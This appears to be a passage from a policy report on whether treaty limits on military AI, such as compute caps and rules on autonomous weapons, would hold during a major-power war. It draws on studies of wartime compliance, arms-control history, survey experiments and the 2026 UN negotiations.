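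Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate a treaty's effect. Germany had ratified the relevant treaties but treated prisoners very differently on its western and eastern fronts, as Chilton points out in *Gaming the Laws of War*. More than half of its Soviet prisoners died. Britain and the United States had joined the 1929 convention on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, so the contrast fits Morrow's finding about joint ratification. But Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and were fighting to destroy the Soviet state, and Soviet ratification would hardly have changed those motives.

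### The deliberate killing of civilians

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimates how many enemy civilians each side killed on purpose in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than states that had not. The same was true of democracies that had joined, and of wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty.

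Strategy explained much more. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they were fighting for expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments kill civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Their measure relies on estimates of civilian deaths, which are often rough, and it is even harder to tell how many of the deaths were intentional.

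The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues examined only the treatment of civilians, the subject with the worst record in Morrow's data. Civilians usually can't retaliate, so a treaty that works through fear of retaliation gives them little protection. Morrow's result is an average over subjects that include gas and prisoners, where the enemy can often retaliate in kind. He did find better conduct when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty for civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property taken together, but prisoners and the wounded could account for all of that improvement.

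The studies also measure different outcomes. If a treaty stopped soldiers from looting villages but the air force kept burning cities, the army's compliance score could improve while the death toll barely changed.

Morrow's 2007 article reports that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it, but Valentino and colleagues found no such benefit for civilians. Neither study gives much reason to think that a signature alone would protect people from AI weapons if a government believed that killing them would help it win.

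### Signing what a state already means to keep

Even a strong link between treaties and good conduct would not prove that the treaties caused the conduct, because governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. Lithuania, for example, never owned cluster munitions, so a statistician using data from before it left the treaty banning them would have counted its compliance as a success for the treaty.

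Morrow accepts this and builds it into his theory. He argues that ratification works partly as a screen, because governments that plan to break a rule have reason not to ratify it. Other governments can therefore treat a failure to ratify as a warning. Ratification was a useful signal for democracies, since those that had ratified behaved better than average and those that hadn't were the worst offenders of any group, partly because of their bombing campaigns. For other governments, an enemy could learn almost nothing from ratification about how they would behave.

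If this pattern held for AI, an American ratification would be more informative than a Chinese one, and an American refusal would be a bad sign. Pressing a reluctant government to sign might also achieve little, since signing would not change its intentions. But the data cover wars only up to 1991, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for a rule about software.

### Forty-four attempts at arms control

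*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) lists 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, wrote it with Megan Lamberth, a former associate fellow there. They count a limit as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, and they allow for partial success.

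By their assessments, six attempts failed outright, three were short-lived, and three collapsed when the Cold War balance disappeared. The outcome of three ancient rules is unknown, and the other 29 attempts succeeded at least in part.

Scharre and Lamberth found that the success of arms control depended most on a weapon's military value. States gave up exploding bullets more readily than nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also more useful militarily. Success was also more likely if the rule was simple, armies could obey it in practice, each side could see what the other was doing, and only a few states had to agree. Complete bans did better than rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others. Complicated limits worked mainly in peacetime treaties between two powers, such as those on American and Soviet missiles.

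A compute cap does well on one criterion, the number of states that matter, but badly on most of the others. Scharre and Lamberth warn that bans on new technology should aim at a weapon's purpose, because technical details go out of date. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is such a detail. Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses might work.

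They also conclude that legal status has little or no bearing on success. Their list seems to support this, since none of the six non-binding or unspoken limits on it failed outright. But the list may omit unspoken understandings that broke down quickly, because these, unlike failed treaties, may have left no record for historians to find. The list is therefore poor evidence that the unwritten Trump–Xi understanding on military AI would last.

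### How the choice of cases changes the failure rate

The failure rate for the same list depends on what counts as a failure. Of the 41 attempts that remain after excluding three ancient rules with unknown results, 6 (15%) failed outright. If short-lived and collapsed limits also count as failures, the total is 12 of 41 (29%).

However, most of the successes were never tested by a general war between major powers. Every limit on the list from the Cold War or later dates from 1959 or after, and no such war has occurred since then. Twelve entries date from 1868 to 1936, the period that led up to and included the world wars. One was a proposed ban on submarines that never took effect, which leaves 11. Five of these covered things armies could easily do without: small exploding bullets, expanding bullets, poison, weapons that cause needless injury, and bayonets with saw teeth. The other six dealt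 with gas (twice), explosives dropped from balloons, the bombing of undefended cities, submarine attacks and the size of navies.

| Cases counted | Number | Failed outright | Failed, collapsed or short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a known result | 41 | 6 (15%) | 12 (29%) |
| Limits from 1868–1936 that took effect | 11 | 3 (27%) | 5 (45%) |
| The same, without the five that cost armies little | 6 | 3 (50%) | 5 (83%) |

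The verdict on each treaty is the same in the top and bottom rows. The cases in the bottom row most closely resemble a war between the United States and China over something both want badly, but there are only six, so reclassifying one would change the rate by 17 percentage points. The only success among the six is the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas.

The results also depend on what counts as one case. Scharre and Lamberth count five American–Russian nuclear agreements as one success but list two separate failures for submarines. They also include an order by Henry VIII restricting who in England could own guns, which was not an agreement between rivals.

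Whether a treaty counts as a success depends on who judges it and when. Scharre and Lamberth call the Biological Weapons Convention generally successful. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, treat it as a warning, because the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while belonging to it and the treaty had no inspectors to catch this. They chose all five arrangements in their study for the lessons they might hold for AI, so the study cannot produce a failure rate. The nuclear agreements that Scharre and Lamberth scored as a success in 2022 ended when New START expired in February 2026. Counting them as a collapse would raise the overall failure rate from 29% to 32%.

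Larger datasets also contain few great-power wars. The First World War alone could supply up to 44 pairs of enemies, with each side's conduct toward the other scored on several subjects, so Morrow's 947 cases contain far fewer than 947 independent pieces of evidence. Valentino and colleagues repeated their analysis without the world wars and got consistent results. This makes their statistics more credible, but the repeated analysis leaves out the two wars most like the one this report considers.

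The United States and the People's Republic of China have fought each other only once, in Korea. Morrow lists that war among the exceptions to reciprocity, because the American-led UN forces largely followed the rules on enemy wounded while Chinese forces did not.

### Counting exits

Members can also end an agreement by leaving it. Helfer (2005) complained in *Exiting Treaties* that lawyers and political scientists had largely ignored withdrawal, although exit clauses are very common. In one random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations, 70% let a party withdraw, while only 19% had an escape clause, which lets a party set aside its obligations without leaving.

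In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed the 86 agreements whose notice periods Finke used as a benchmark for an AI treaty. These periods show what negotiators usually accept, but not whether a long notice period would keep a government in a treaty during a war, since the government could break its promise to give notice.

Treaty withdrawals tend to come in clusters. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally ended 176 bilateral investment treaties, and India, Ecuador and Indonesia accounted for 121 of them. These three countries objected to the way foreign investors could sue them, and were not at war with their treaty partners. Such statistics mostly reflect peacetime politics, so they are a weak guide to what two countries at war would do.

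*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that one departure seldom threatens an international organisation, but that several close together can hasten its end. Losing a region's dominant power may do the same, because the organisation loses money, leadership and legitimacy, though such a power sometimes threatens to leave only to force reforms. The Ottawa treaty survived a cluster of five departures, but none of those members was a dominant power. A worldwide compute cap would depend mainly on two countries, and a war between them could drive both out within the same few months.

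## Survey experiments on moral limits when survival is at stake

The datasets on past wars record what armies did, but rarely why, and they include few major powers that feared destruction. Many people assume that countries observe moral limits in war only until their survival is in doubt. If so, a limit on military AI would fail in the war where it was most needed. Philosophers have long debated whether it is ever right to break a moral limit when a country's survival is at stake. More recently, political scientists have used survey experiments to test what ordinary people would accept.

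In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of a short story, called a vignette, and ask them what the government should do. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in answers between the groups almost certainly comes from the difference in the story.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

The best-known defence of breaking the rules to survive is in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer holds that armies may not deliberately attack civilians, except in a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent, meaning that the country is about to lose and has no lawful way left to save itself. It must also be unusual and horrifying, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people, and not just the loss of a province. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* notes that the exception applies only to the victim of aggression.

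Walzer therefore defends the British bombing of German cities, with some hesitation, only for the period when Britain stood alone after the fall of France. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and the emergency was passing. Britain's order to make civilian morale the main target came in February of that year, after the period he defends. He condemns the later bombing, which made up most of the campaign and included the destruction of Dresden in 1945. He also condemns the atomic bombing of Japan, which by then could not have conquered the United States.

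In Walzer's view, even leaders who are right to break the rule against killing civilians in an emergency do something terrible and remain guilty of it. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands.

### Objections to the exception

Governments could easily abuse a supreme emergency exception, since any government in a hard war can claim that the nation's survival is at stake. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer by pointing out how narrow the exception is. The war must be just, the attacks must be necessary, and the defeat they prevent must be imminent and morally disastrous. But the government that wants the exception also decides whether it meets these conditions. The "supreme interests" clauses in arms control treaties have the same weakness.

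Leaders may also misjudge the danger in good faith, or overestimate what breaking the rule will achieve. In 1941 most British bomber crews could not find their targets, so Britain may have given up the rule for a weapon that did little to prevent defeat. Walzer accepts that leaders have to gamble, committing a definite crime to avert an uncertain but far greater evil. A leader who keeps the rule is gambling too. But this argument justifies breaking the rule only if doing so has a reasonable chance of helping, and frightened governments are poor judges of whether it does.

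Other critics object that Walzer lets a state kill thousands of bystanders to save itself, though he doesn't let a person kill even one to save their own life. Walzer answers that a political community carries a way of life across generations, so its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of its current members. The philosopher Tony Coady objects that this ties the exception to established states, according to a review by Lowy, in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*. A stateless people facing massacre might have an equally good claim. If they do, some terrorists could use the argument too. Nathanson (2012), in *The supreme emergency exception*, observes that Walzer would have a strong basis for condemning all terrorism if he dropped the exception. Lund thinks Walzer can consistently value political communities and still condemn terrorism.

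Armies regularly launch attacks that they know will kill innocent people, even if they do not intend the deaths. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu argues that leaders who order such attacks already face the moral problem that Walzer wrongly reserves for a supreme emergency.

Walzer's argument is about killing civilians, so it applies to some AI limits better than others. It might apply to letting drones choose their own targets if that meant many more civilians would die. Training a model above a compute cap kills nobody directly, so a government would seem to need much less justification for it. However, if Scher and colleagues are right that such a model could cause human extinction, the government would be risking every community to save its own, which Walzer's argument does not justify.

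### Experiments on nuclear weapons

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as unthinkable. Respondents read about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that the United States could destroy with either nuclear or conventional weapons. They were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those were more likely to work. In one version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional strike. According to a reader's comment below Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it, so some people would accept a nuclear attack that they would not have chosen themselves.

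Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons did so because they worried that using nuclear weapons first would set a dangerous precedent, not because of moral objections, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011). They feared that other countries would later use nuclear weapons on the United States or its allies, so their restraint was partly a form of reciprocity.

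Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then gave Americans a choice like President Truman's in 1945. Participants read a mock news article in which Iran had broken a nuclear agreement and the United States had imposed severe sanctions. Iran responded by attacking an American aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The United States could continue with a ground war that might kill 20,000 of its soldiers, or shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on civilians.

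About 60% approved of the strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost as many did when it would kill two million, Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017). Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favoured the death penalty for murderers, according to Stanford News (2017). Fewer people chose the strike when Sagan and Valentino tried a version with a diplomatic way to end the war.

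The United States was not about to be conquered in either story. Losing 20,000 soldiers would fall far short of Walzer's supreme emergency, so Walzer would forbid the strike that most respondents approved. The experiments therefore suggest that much of the public would break a moral limit long before survival is at stake, which is more worrying for AI agreements than if people broke limits only to survive.

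### Other countries, and signs of stronger restraint

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons and kill civilians. For *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing, and the French and Americans were about equal. Israelis have more reason than the others to fear for their country's survival, so the ranking fits the idea that fear weakens moral limits. But the countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers could not randomly assign fear. Individuals' willingness also depended partly on how much they valued compatriots over foreigners and how strongly they believed in retribution.

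A researcher writing in Lawfare surveyed people in the United States and India. Between 37% and 54% supported using nuclear weapons, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country launched the attack rather than their own. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons. An attack on China could bring nuclear retaliation, and people who knew this might answer very differently.

Other studies have found more restraint. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) described military strikes to Americans and randomly varied the weapon, its effectiveness and the expected civilian deaths. Civilian deaths influenced support the most, but people also objected to certain types of weapon regardless of the other two factors. This is evidence of a real taboo, because people who cared only about results would not object to the weapon itself.

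Herzog's finding on civilian deaths seems to contradict Sagan and Valentino, whose respondents answered much the same way when the death toll was twenty times higher. The studies' designs may explain much of the difference. Each of Sagan and Valentino's respondents saw only one death toll, and 100,000 and two million can both seem unimaginably large without a comparison. Experiments like Herzog's usually show each person several strikes, which makes differences in death tolls easier to notice.

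Early findings also suggest that nuclear threats can make people more cautious. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, directs a laboratory that surveyed the public and members of the armed forces about nuclear weapons. In the university's account, Carpenter said the initial findings challenged the idea that the nuclear taboo is eroding, and that the new era of threats seemed to be strengthening the desire for restraint. The team had not yet fully analysed the data.

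### Autonomous weapons that protect troops

In 2013, Carpenter also ran an early survey on autonomous weapons and found that about 55% of Americans opposed them. Campaigners for a ban used such results to invoke the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists.

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania then tested how firm the opposition to autonomous weapons was. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), which summarises and defends the experiment, he concludes that opposition is "contextual". Without any context, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when the vignette presented the weapons as more necessary, for example because they protected American troops. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research,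 reports figures from what appears to be the same experiment, with 61% support when the weapons protected soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and worked no better.

Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had tested only reasons to support the weapons. None of the vignettes described a machine that malfunctioned or killed civilians. People will support torture more readily if a survey tells them that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, but this doesn't prove they have no moral objection to it. Horowitz replied that earlier surveys had already shown opposition to the weapons, so the useful test was whether favourable information could reduce it. Some respondents had also read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons.

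Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people believe before anyone tries to persuade them. Horowitz's vignettes come closer to what people would hear in a war, when their government would tell them that autonomous weapons were saving soldiers' lives.

Public support for autonomous weapons also depends on their accuracy. *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for an operation against insurgents. Most were wary of the autonomous drone at first, but opinion shifted quickly in its favour when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling respondents that commanders would take responsibility for mistakes had no clear effect. If autonomous weapons become more accurate than human operators, public opposition may fade even without a war.

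### When rivals have the weapons

Rival programmes have a similar effect. Horowitz said in a lecture that moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying autonomous weapons (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News). A Gallup poll also found a large but incomplete change (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

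| Question to Americans | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, with no context (Horowitz) | 38% | 48% |
| US development of AI-enabled weapons (Vigers and Lall) | 39% | 48% |
| The same, if other nations develop them first (Vigers and Lall) | 53% | 32% |

Support rose by 14 percentage points, from a minority to a majority, but almost a third of Americans remained opposed. The poll question was only about developing the weapons, so some of those who changed their answer might want their country to have them as a deterrent and never use them first.

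*AI on the Battlefield?* tested the same idea with 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among those told that rivals were already developing them, and also among those told that allies were. Fear of an enemy cannot easily explain the second result. People may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries are building it, or they may not want to fall behind any country. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so Americans who want their country to match a rival's weapons can still want both countries to limit them.

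The type of enemy may matter less. In an experiment for *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told some people in the United States, China, Germany and Brazil that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that this made no significant difference to support for using the weapons, while the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Overall support was highest in China. An aggressive state does not necessarily threaten to destroy the respondent's own country, so the result does not rule out a stronger reaction in a fight for survival.

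### Public attitudes in 2026

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

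Unexpectedly, people who saw AI as riskier for society were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may think their own army needs a technology if it is dangerous. But people who see AI as risky may simply think it is important, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon, but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole. A rule against fully autonomous killing would therefore have more public support than a general limit on military AI.

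Two American polls from early 2026 found considerable support for limits on AI, following a dispute in which the Pentagon penalised the AI company Anthropic for trying to restrict how the military used its models. In a poll of 25 February reported by ITIF (2026), 53% said AI companies should be able to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29% said they should have to give the military full access. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that three quarters of 2,200 adults polled on 6–8 March supported limits on both. The organisation campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

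The March poll was taken a week after the United States had begun bombing Iran again, and a large majority still favoured limits. But Iran could not threaten the survival of the United States, and support for limits might have been much lower if the enemy had been China.

### From respondents to leaders

Most people who answer these surveys will never make wartime decisions. Leaders have advisers, secret intelligence and responsibility for the result, which could make them more careful or more ruthless. In 2011 the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money noted that almost nobody in either American party had seriously proposed a preventive nuclear attack on Iran, even though much of the public would apparently accept the use of nuclear weapons in some circumstances. The United States has since fought Iran without using nuclear weapons, although it did not face the choice in Sagan and Valentino's scenario.

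Vignettes also give respondents a certainty that leaders never have. A respondent learns that an invasion will kill 20,000 people and that a bomb will end the war, whereas Truman had only disputed estimates. Respondents face no consequences for a careless answer either. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the nuclear experiments for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and instead use statements Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. *Nuclear Shibboleths* goes further, arguing that the experiments rest on theoretical mistakes that make them a poor guide to why countries have not used nuclear weapons.

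The public's answers are more useful as evidence of what people would let a government do. Public opinion can influence decision-makers. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing polling data changed politicians' views on international issues, and Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made officers wary of recommending force. The survey experiments suggest that in an American war over Taiwan, the public would do little to stop a president from dropping an AI limit if the president could say that the limit was getting soldiers killed. The experiments are weaker evidence about China, where leaders do not face competitive elections and people may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

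None of the experiments described here tested whether people think their country should break an AI agreement to survive when it is about to be conquered. None covered compute caps either. Most people have never heard of a compute cap, so their answers would probably depend heavily on how the researcher explained it.

### Three reasons to break a limit

When someone approves of breaking a limit, researchers often cannot tell whether that person has given up a moral belief, thinks an exception is justified, or expects the enemy to cheat first. Each reason has different implications for what happens after the war.

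If officers stopped believing that it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, peace would not restore that belief, so a suspended agreement could break down permanently. Beliefs can recover over a longer period, however. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, and Stanford News reports that approval has since fallen. Much of the change may have come from new generations rather than from people changing their minds.

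Like Walzer, an officer who believes in an exception still thinks the act is wrong but thinks losing the war would be worse. This belief should make the limit easier to restore, because the reason for breaking it ends with the emergency. Some of Sagan and Valentino's respondents seem to have reasoned this way, since fewer chose the nuclear strike when diplomacy could also end the war. People who had no objection to killing civilians would have had less reason to prefer diplomacy.

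People who stop supporting a ban on autonomous weapons because they expect the enemy to cheat may not have changed their moral views. They might still support the ban if they could be sure that the other side was keeping it too. The Gallup results fit this explanation, and so does the finding in *AI on the Battlefield?* that foreign competition raised support for the weapons without reducing support for global limits. Better verification could restore these people's support, but verification is hardest to get during war.

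A simple approve-or-disapprove question groups these people together. Researchers could separate them by asking whether the act is still wrong, and whether the respondent would keep the limit if neutral inspectors confirmed that the enemy was complying. It would be even more useful to ask these questions of the officers and officials who would advise a president during a war.

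## Rules for military AI during the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Some officials have already had to decide on limits for AI during wars. While Russia was fighting Ukraine and the United States was bombing Iran, diplomats in Geneva argued over rules for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon argued with an American company over what the military could do with its AI. Neither war is a direct fight between major powers. Iran could not conquer the United States and Ukraine could not conquer Russia, so the stronger side in each war had less reason to drop a limit than it would against an equal. A rule that failed in these wars would probably fail in a US–China war too, but a rule's survival in them is only weak evidence that it would survive a war between equals.

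### The veto in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. This weakness predates both wars, and the parties last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

Russia has used its veto on procedure as well as substance. In November 2023 it objected to letting observers, such as campaign groups, take part in the parties' annual meeting. The parties had to hold the whole meeting informally and negotiate the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A year later Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the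 parties met informally again (Varella 2024, in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*).

The work continued despite this obstruction. The 2023 meeting gave a group of government experts three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days in all. One session began on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and delegates worked on the draft as planned (Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

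### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, which negotiators had sought for a decade. It also affirms that armies need human control and judgment to comply with the law of war, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on weakening the draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer covers the design and development of weapons, refers only to the law of war instead of all international law, and omits ethics. It also no longer requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed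 a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

These cuts weaken the idea of human control. An officer who launches a weapon without being able to predict what it will do has little control over it. The chair of the experts' group, Robert in den Bosch, pointed out that the text still expects armies to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. That standard is weaker, and each army would judge its own compliance.

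A week after the experts finished, the parties explained what they wanted next, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said states live with "different security realities". China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

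Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa asked for negotiations. Norway borders Russia, and the Philippines has a long-running territorial dispute with China, so having a dangerous neighbour does not always lead a government to oppose limits on military AI.

Singapore made the best case for patience, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to build and use these weapons. The Ottawa treaty on landmines partly supports this view, since members near Russia left when they felt threatened by a country that had never joined. But waiting for Russia and the United States lets them decide whether any rules exist, even for countries that would gladly accept them.

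### The review conference of November 2026

The parties then met for a five-yearly review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), it blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

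Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. In the final hours, several supporters of binding rules softened their demands because they feared leaving without an agreement. The conference then agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

The instrument need not be binding. Under the mandate, experts may recommend its legal form, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding treaty was "still open" (Anews). The parties also used the word "elaborate" in their December 2021 mandate, but only for "possible measures". An instrument is a more definite goal, and it took five years of work to make that change.

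A majority of the parties could have called a conference to negotiate a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention, as Panama suggested. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, had advised governments in August that they had a procedural option if consensus failed. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, more than half of the 128. They did not call a conference, probably because they would still have needed Russia and the United States to agree to its result.

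### Who opposed binding rules

Accounts from the conference agree that Russia led the opposition and that other military powers also resisted. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel did not want binding rules, according to Stanciuc's summary of the report. Diplomats said that of the two largest opponents, Russia deliberately obstructed the talks and acted in bad faith, while the United States looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

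The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Antena 3 lists both among the opponents of a binding law. Stanciuc reports that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany supported an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate for negotiations.

Ukraine, China and Iran all supported a new protocol or said they were open to one, according to Antena 3. All three had been more hesitant before. China and Iran abstained in 2023, when a UN General Assembly committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). They abstained again in 2024, and Ukraine joined them (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024)).

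Their support for a treaty in 2026 is weak evidence that they would accept its limits, because Russia was certain to block one and other governments could favour it without being bound by it. China's position would also allow most of the weapons it might want. In 2021 it backed a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its working paper the next year classed them as unacceptable only if they were lethal, could not be switched off and learned beyond human expectations, and few armies would want to build such a weapon.

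Ukraine may give up more by supporting a ban, since it relies on drones and is adding autonomy to them. But the text under discussion had already lost many of its stricter provisions, and Ukraine may also have wanted to stand with its European allies against Russia. Its vote in a conference that could not produce a treaty is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own drones during the war.

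### Did the wars cause the deadlock?

Most of the leading opponents of binding rules already opposed them before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. At a meeting in November 2018, Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support negotiating a treaty there or anywhere else. Russia single-handedly got the next year's talks cut from ten days to seven (Future of Life Institute, *Handful of Countries Including the US and Russia Hamper Discussions*, 2018). At the review conference of December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021).

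| Country | Before the 2022 invasion | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Refused a treaty and shortened the talks | Led the opposition and blocked formal sessions |
| United States | Refused a treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct | Proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Israel | Refused a treaty | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | Refused a treaty | Resisted binding rules |
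| India | Helped block negotiations | Asked for more time to deliberate |
| China | Favoured a ban on use only | Open to a protocol |

The wars therefore did not create the deadlock. Governments that were investing heavily in military AI did not want a treaty to restrict it, and the consensus rule let them block one. Support for binding rules grew during the fighting. In 2021, Human Rights Watch named 40 countries that wanted new law, and by September 2026 it counted 76 in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Some may have joined because drones in Ukraine made the danger easier to see.

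War could still have hardened some positions. Russia's procedural tactics became more disruptive after 2022, although it had used milder ones before. A better hint is that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained alongside Ukraine in the 2024 vote, and the first four left the landmine treaty soon afterwards. In March 2026 the chair of the experts' group expected no treaty by the UN secretary-general's deadline that year, and Al-Monitor (2026) mentioned the landmine withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks. Fear of Russia seems to have made these governments cautious about new limits, but Russia and the United States already had the same veto.

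American policy changed for a different reason. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons, although it opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. In late 2025, under a new administration, it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* also records a vote on a demand for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The American, British and French governments had publicly committed themselves to such control in 2022, so a government may follow a practice and still oppose an international rule requiring it.

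### The REAIM summit of February 2026

The United States and China, the two most important countries, also did not endorse the voluntary declaration on military AI from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing and training.

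The series had started with more agreement. Both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the second summit's document in Seoul in 2024, but China, which was at peace, did not. The United States dropped out three weeks before it went back to war with Iran. It had already refused to sign the civilian AI statement in Paris a year earlier, so a general dislike of international AI rules explains its decision better than the war does.

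Ukraine signed the principles in A Coruña during the largest war in Europe since 1945. They did not require it to give up any weapon, and many of them describe what a competent army would want anyway, since a drone that attacks the wrong target is wasted. Countries at war can accept such rules because the rules require little of them.

At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". A non-binding declaration cannot solve it, because it gives governments no way to check whether their adversaries are complying.

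### Does the drone war prove that governance fails?

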